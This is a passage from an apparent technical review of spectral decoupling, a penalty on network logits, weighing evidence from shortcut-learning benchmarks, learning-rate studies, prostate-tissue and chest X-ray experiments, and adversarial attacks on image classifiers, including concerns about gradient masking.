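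We can estimate the effect of moving only the threshold on this network. If the logits in every group were normally distributed with the same spread, lowering the threshold until the network recognised 83% of blond men as blond would leave it correct on about 88% of non-blond people and 90% of faces overall. The SD network in *Gradient Starvation* had the same worst-group accuracy and an average accuracy of 91.6%. The estimate is crude and the two networks differ in size, but it suggests that moving the threshold could produce much of the original CelebA gain, with a somewhat larger loss of average accuracy.

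Waterbirds is a better test, because a lower threshold helps waterbirds on land but hurts landbirds on water. Lim and colleagues' ordinary network correctly classified 47% of waterbirds on land and 76% of landbirds on water. Under the same assumption about the logits, the best threshold would give both groups about 62%. To do better, a network would have to depend less on the background or recognise the birds better. SD reached 80.5% on this dataset, though with a larger network whose ERM baseline was 70.8%. Without accuracies for each group, we can't tell how much of that 10-point gain a different threshold would have given.

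The obvious control is ERM with balanced classes. Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing classes or groups, by dropping or reweighting examples, matched the best methods of the time with no extra settings to tune. Puli and colleagues suggest comparing ERM and margin control on balanced subsets, but their main comparison trains both on the full, unbalanced data. Neither their paper nor *Gradient Starvation* gives a worst-group figure for plain SD on these datasets. Such a figure would show how much the penalty helps without the class-specific settings.

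### Could a higher learning rate do the same?

A low learning rate, which makes each training step small, is another likely cause of the low ERM baseline in the original experiment. With weight decay of 0.1, Puli and colleagues improved ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about 20 points just by raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001.

They explain this as accidental margin control, in which large steps and strong weight decay make training unstable and so stop the margins from growing. Their best ERM network had a loss of about 0.4 both on examples that fit the shortcut and on exceptions. If every example had that loss, every margin would be about 0.7. With the lower learning rate, the exceptions had higher losses than the other examples, and so smaller margins.

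The best ERM setting combined the highest learning rate and the strongest weight decay tested. Larger values might have done better, so even the tuned baseline may be lower than what ERM can achieve.

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of learning rate much more widely. They trained several network designs on artificial and natural datasets with shortcuts, usually until training accuracy reached 100%, and averaged results over at least three runs. For the artificial datasets, they measured accuracy on test images where the shortcut was unrelated to the label. Each image in one of these datasets, Double MNIST, shows two digits. The left digit determines the label, and a brighter digit on the right matches the label in 97.5% of the training images.

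| Dataset | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Coloured MNIST, ten classes | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| CelebA, worst group | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Changing the learning rate alone produced these ranges, and higher rates generally did better until training broke down. The gain on CelebA was only 7 points, and the best result there was far below the 72.8% that Puli and colleagues got from tuned ERM. The two studies used different networks. Puli and colleagues also stopped training at the best point for the worst group, which may account for much of their higher score.

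Barsbey and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation. They argue that a high learning rate makes the logits grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in the shortcut, and the few examples where the shortcut is wrong then dominate the updates.

Suppose 2.5% of examples are exceptions to the shortcut and the network relies only on the shortcut. The exceptions supply 16% of the training signal if typical examples have a margin of 2 and exceptions have a margin of −2, but 79% if the margins are 5 and −5. High confidence in the shortcut therefore creates strong pressure to abandon it. With a low learning rate, the network becomes confident more slowly and can memorise the exceptions before that pressure builds up.

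On several datasets, test accuracy was higher when the exceptions' share of the loss reached a higher peak during training. This fits the explanation, but both quantities depend on the learning rate, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. In another experiment, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 after about 1,000 steps kept nearly all of the benefit, which suggests that the effect happens early.

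Barsbey and colleagues also tested whether high learning rates even out the margins, by dividing the average loss on typical examples by the average loss on exceptions. Equal margins would give a ratio of 1. On Double MNIST the ratio was 0.0095 with a low learning rate and 0.0000074 with a high one, so the high rate made the losses far less equal. On coloured MNIST the ratio was almost the same at both learning rates. This is good evidence against the margin explanation for these datasets, but the explanation could still hold for CelebA, where Puli and colleagues used strong weight decay and stopped early. Barsbey and colleagues mostly trained to perfect accuracy without weight decay. Weight decay keeps logits small, so a high learning rate could have a different effect when combined with it.

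MNIST-CIFAR pairs each small photograph with a digit that usually matches the photograph's class. Other settings mattered besides the learning rate. The supplement gives the range of test accuracies from varying one setting at a time.

| Setting varied | Coloured MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72–92% | 24–47% | 88–96% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 72–90% | 24–47% | 87–97% |
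| Batch size | 68–90% | 26–46% | 85–97% |
| Momentum | 68–91% | 26–46% | 86–96% |
| Focal loss | 68–92% | 26–40% | 85–96% |

Momentum carries part of each update over into the next, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already gets right. Each setting can move accuracy by 8 to 24 points, so the result for "ordinary training" depends heavily on the settings used. Combining a high learning rate with a penalty on the squared weights did slightly better still, reaching 94% on coloured MNIST.

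Barsbey and colleagues did not test SD, but they recommend comparing any new method against ERM with a high learning rate. Puli and colleagues partly met that standard by tuning the learning rate for both ERM and SD, though they tried only two learning rates for each dataset. SD still performed better than ERM.

### Tests on recent models

These benchmarks are still in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) evaluates its method on all three and on coloured MNIST. But SD is not a standard baseline. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, tests its method on Waterbirds and CelebA against eight others, including Group DRO, JTT and CNC, but not SD.

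Lim and colleagues ran the most recent direct test, but the average accuracies they report could easily obscure a gain as large as the one Puli and colleagues found. Waterbirds on land make up about 12% of a test set with balanced backgrounds and the usual proportions of waterbirds and landbirds. If SD had improved accuracy on that group by 10 points and changed nothing else, the average would have risen by about 1 point.

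There appears to be no published test of SD on a large pretrained language model from 2025 or 2026. The closest is the CivilComments result with BERT, a model that is tiny by current standards. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies the term gradient starvation to fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on chosen examples. It argues that common words and phrases dominate training before the model learns the rarer words that carry most of the meaning. This argument doesn't show whether penalising logits would help.

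*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) removes shortcuts after fine-tuning instead of during it. It compresses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's weights, on the hypothesis that the shortcut lies in the weaker directions of that change. On CivilComments, this cut a measure of reliance on the shortcut to about 30% of its original value, while accuracy stayed at about 81%. In the theory behind SD, by contrast, the shortcut is usually a strong feature. The two ideas concern different matrices, so they don't contradict each other, but shortcuts in a fine-tuned model may not look like the dominant early features that SD was designed to restrain.

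## What happened with medical scans and adversarial images?

On medical scans, spectral decoupling helped networks handle blurring, altered staining and slides from another hospital, but there is little evidence that it stopped them using shortcuts. On small photographs, it raised accuracy on adversarial images by up to 38 points. A very similar penalty produced similar gains in 2018, but those gains mostly disappeared when other researchers used stronger attacks.

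### An artificial shortcut in prostate tissue

Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks to find cancer in microscope images of prostate tissue. They cut each slide into small tiles, each either cancerous or benign. To create a shortcut, they added 16 small squares, called cutouts, to 25% of the benign training tiles but 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, every cancerous tile had cutouts and no benign tile did, so a network that relied on cutouts as a sign of benign tissue would miss cancers.

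They also trained control networks with cutouts on every tile, which made the cutouts uninformative. The table gives averages over five networks. The last column can be calculated from the other two if accuracy weights both classes equally.

| Training | Accuracy | Cancerous tiles correct | Benign tiles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% | 52.3% | 98.1% |
| SD | 83.7% | 71.5% | 95.9% |
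| Weight decay, uninformative cutouts | 87.5% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The plain SD penalty did not help, but a variant with separate targets for the two classes closed about two thirds of the gap to the control networks. The variant needed extensive tuning, and small changes to the final values made it significantly less accurate. As in the coloured-digit experiment, the researchers tuned these values on the test data. They present the result only as a demonstration that SD can offer some control over what a network learns.

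They also compared class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. The maps did not differ significantly between SD and weight decay. They are coarse compared with squares 8 pixels wide, so they could have missed a real difference, but they do not support the idea that SD made the networks rely less on the cutouts and more on the tissue.

The separate settings for each class also lower the threshold for predicting cancer. This is a problem because, in this test set, anything that makes a network predict cancer more often will offset the effect of the cutouts. If the logits in each class were normally distributed with the same spread, changing only the threshold of the weight-decay networks could raise their accuracy from 75% to about 86%, above SD's 84%. With the best threshold for each method, SD would score about 88%, so its advantage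 would shrink from 8.5 points to about 2. Finding the best threshold would require the test labels, but so did tuning SD. Adding cutouts to some of the benign test tiles would have made it easier to distinguish a lower threshold from less reliance on the shortcut.

The experiment is also a limited test of gradient starvation. Only about 14% of the training tiles had cutouts, so the network had to learn what cancer looks like in order to classify the rest. The weight-decay networks probably learned this and then gave the cutouts too much weight. Even an ideal model would lower its logit for cancer by 2.3 when a tile had cutouts, because benign tiles in the training data were ten times as likely as cancerous ones to have them.

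### Blurring, staining and other hospitals

The other prostate experiments had no built-in shortcut. They used the plain penalty, with a λ of 0.01 chosen on validation patients from the same hospital. In one of them, Pohjonen and colleagues altered the test tiles by increasing amounts. They trained the networks with *augmentation*, random changes to the training images that teach a network to tolerate such changes. These included sharpening, but not blurring or fading of the stains.

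| Change to test tiles | Included in training? | SD's gain over weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest sharpening | yes | 4.6 points |
| Heavy blurring | no | 12.4 points |
| Fading of eosin, which colours muscle and connective tissue | no | 1.2 to 8.5 points |
| Fading of haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei | no | no clear gain |

When augmentation included the type of change being tested, it helped far more than SD. Without augmentation, the accuracy of the weight-decay networks fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Augmentation raised their accuracy under the strongest sharpening by almost 40 points. SD was most useful for changes that nobody had thought to include in the augmentation.

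The researchers then tested the networks on four sets of real slides, each less like the training data than the one before. All the training slides came from one scanner at Helsinki University Hospital. The test slides came from other patients on the same scanner, from a second scanner, from 60 patients treated about five years later, and from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. SD beat weight decay on all four sets, and its advantage grew with each one, from 0.35 points to 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5.

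We would expect this pattern if SD helps networks deal with unfamiliar images. However, networks usually make more mistakes on such images, which leaves more room for improvement. The comparison also slightly favours SD, because the researchers tried six values of λ but kept weight decay fixed at 0.0001.

Much of SD's gain on the Dutch slides seems to come from differences in staining. When the researchers faded the eosin in these slides, the weight-decay networks became more accurate. Adjusting both stains to match the training slides raised their accuracy by 7.5 points, closing most of the 9.5-point gap with SD. SD was still about 2 points ahead without this adjustment, which takes a lot of computation, while SD takes almost none.

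The plain penalty helped with blurring and staining but did nothing against the cutouts. If SD helped in both cases by making networks learn more features, we would expect at least some effect on the cutouts. A network with more features might still perform better when blurring destroys one of them, but these experiments did not measure which features the networks used.

### COVID-19 and the source of the scan

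The study's most realistic test of shortcut learning used chest X-rays. Pohjonen and colleagues trained one set of networks to detect COVID-19 on 9,171 scans from a Spanish collection, in which positive and negative cases came from similar sources. They trained a second set on the same scans plus 114,227 negative scans from a single medical centre in Valencia. In the combined data, a network could get most answers right just by recognising scans from that centre. They tested both sets of networks on a separate international collection.

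They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so lowering the threshold can't produce a gain here, though it could with the cutouts.

Although the combined training set was more than ten times as large, AUROC fell by 0.065 for one method and 0.067 for the other. If SD had reduced reliance on the source of the scans, its score should have fallen less. The researchers conclude that SD did not prevent shortcut learning in this case, and suggest that the shortcut was too easy to learn. The added scans were all negative, so some of the fall may have come from positive cases becoming much rarer.

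It is unclear whether SD or weight decay scored higher. The article gives AUROCs of 0.812 and 0.747 for weight decay and 0.778 and 0.711 for SD, yet it repeatedly describes SD as significantly better. A preprint of the study by Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021), *Training robust deep learning models for medical imaging tasks with spectral decoupling*, contains the same contradiction. The simplest explanation is that both texts swap the two methods' scores, which would put SD ahead by about 0.035 with either training set. If the printed scores are correct, SD did worse than weight decay both times. In either case, the drop in score between training sets is nearly the same for both methods, so the conclusion about shortcuts still holds.

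The article reports p-values as small as 10⁻⁵⁶ for the difference between the methods. The researchers averaged the predictions of five networks for each method and compared the two averages, so the p-values reflect uncertainty about the test scans but not how much the result would vary with newly trained networks.

The validation scans came from the same sources as the training scans, so tuning could not favor networks that ignored those sources. Hospitals that don't suspect a shortcut would have the same problem. But in the cutout experiment, the researchers tuned SD on data in which the shortcut failed. That was the only experiment in the study where SD appeared to counter a known shortcut.

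Pohjonen and colleagues state in their summary that SD prevents overfitting on easily learned features, but in their limitations they acknowledge that its advantage may come entirely from greater robustness to changes in the images. The second explanation fits their results better. They also recommend SD for all neural networks intended for clinical use, which is a lot to conclude from one type of cancer and one lung disease.

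### Attacks on small photographs

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is a common way to find one. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back within the allowed amount of change if it has gone beyond it, and repeats.

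*Gradient Starvation* uses PGD on the CIFAR photographs to estimate how much an image must change before the network classifies it differently. The table gives a four-layer network's accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.05, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary images: ERM | Ordinary images: SD | Attacked images: ERM | Attacked images: SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 92.8% | 92.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% |
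| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 69.2% | 70.5% | 14.3% | 24.9% |

SD more than doubled accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images without reducing accuracy on ordinary ones. The researchers chose λ by the average of the two accuracies, so they tuned SD partly for this attack. They interpret the gain as a by-product of the network learning more features, which moves the decision boundary further from the images.

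SD can make a network more robust only by changing its decision boundary, and shrinking the logits doesn't do that by itself. If every logit is divided by ten, exactly the same alterations still fool the network. With more than two classes, though, the division changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which can change the direction a gradient-based attack takes.

Learning more features may not move the boundary in the right direction. Tsilivis and Kempe found that many weak NTK features on such photographs are fragile, so a network that relied more on them could be easier to fool.

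An attack can fail even when a harmful alteration exists. Accuracy under PGD is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, which may be much lower.

### Logit squeezing

Two years before SD, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed *logit squeezing* in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. It penalises the size of the logits to discourage overconfidence. They used it as an alternative to *adversarial training*, which trains the network on attacked images and needs more computation because it repeats the attack throughout training.

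On MNIST digits, their network with logit squeezing got 86.4% of the attacked images right, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. They also added random noise to the training images, and noise alone raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to about 25%. The attack took 40 steps from a single random starting point.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks with this method and tested them more thoroughly. They first repeated the standard attack, then used more and larger steps, and finally restarted this stronger attack from many random points. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly in every attempt.

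| Network | Standard attack | Stronger attack, one start | Stronger attack, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked better than adversarial training under the standard attack but worse under the strongest one. Testing with a weak attack can therefore rank two methods wrongly and overstate how robust they are.

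Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images to find out why. In the networks with logit squeezing, the loss often had many small peaks. PGD climbs towards higher loss, so it can get stuck on one of these peaks even when a successful alteration exists elsewhere within the allowed distance. Researchers call this kind of failure *gradient masking*. The network still has weak points, but the gradient no longer leads the attack to them.

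*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives an independent check because it doesn't use the network's gradients. It changes the colours in randomly placed squares and keeps each change that brings the network closer to a mistake. A single run on the networks from the earlier study cut the accuracy of those trained with logit squeezing to 2.6% on MNIST and 7.2% on CIFAR-10. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, was too weak for this check and left the MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy in tests by Mosbach and colleagues.

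Adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarially altered copy, had a similar problem. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, but a stronger attack in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reduced it to 0.6%.

Some later work was more favourable to penalties on the logits. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports that the two methods in its title can beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both under attack and on ordinary images. But *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) cites evidence that logit squeezing seems to mask gradients instead of making networks more robust. It describes the value of combining logit squeezing with adversarial training as still unclear.

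Label smoothing limits confidence in much the same way as SD and can cause the same problem. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combines label smoothing with a simple form of adversarial training, and shows that the resulting network does well against PGD attacks partly because the smoothing masks the gradients.

### Did the SD experiment rule out gradient masking?

*Gradient Starvation* does not rule it out. The paper reports results only for PGD and includes no attack that works without gradients. It doesn't give the number of PGD steps or restarts, or discuss logit squeezing. The 67.7% on CIFAR-10 is therefore an upper limit, and the history of logit squeezing is a good reason to suspect the true figure is lower.

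The result for ordinary training is also puzzling. If the perturbation size of 0.05 is the most that any pixel can change, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is only slightly smaller than the 0.063 that Mosbach and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10. Their undefended network scored 0.0% even under the standard attack, but the ERM network in *Gradient Starvation* scored 30.1%. The networks differed, but a gap this large suggests that the attack was weak or the paper measured perturbation size differently.

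SD may still do better than logit squeezing did. Its λ on CIFAR-10 was 0.01, while Mosbach and colleagues used 0.25 for logit squeezing. Even if the two papers scale the penalty somewhat differently, SD's was probably much weaker and may have distorted the loss less. A weak penalty could also move the decision boundary a little while masking some of the gradient, and then part of the gain would survive a stronger attack.

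Gradient masking can't explain the gains on blurred and restained tissue, because the researchers changed the images in the same way for every network and didn't use gradients to choose the changes. It also can't explain the wider margin on the two-moons data, because the margin is visible in the plot of the decision boundary.
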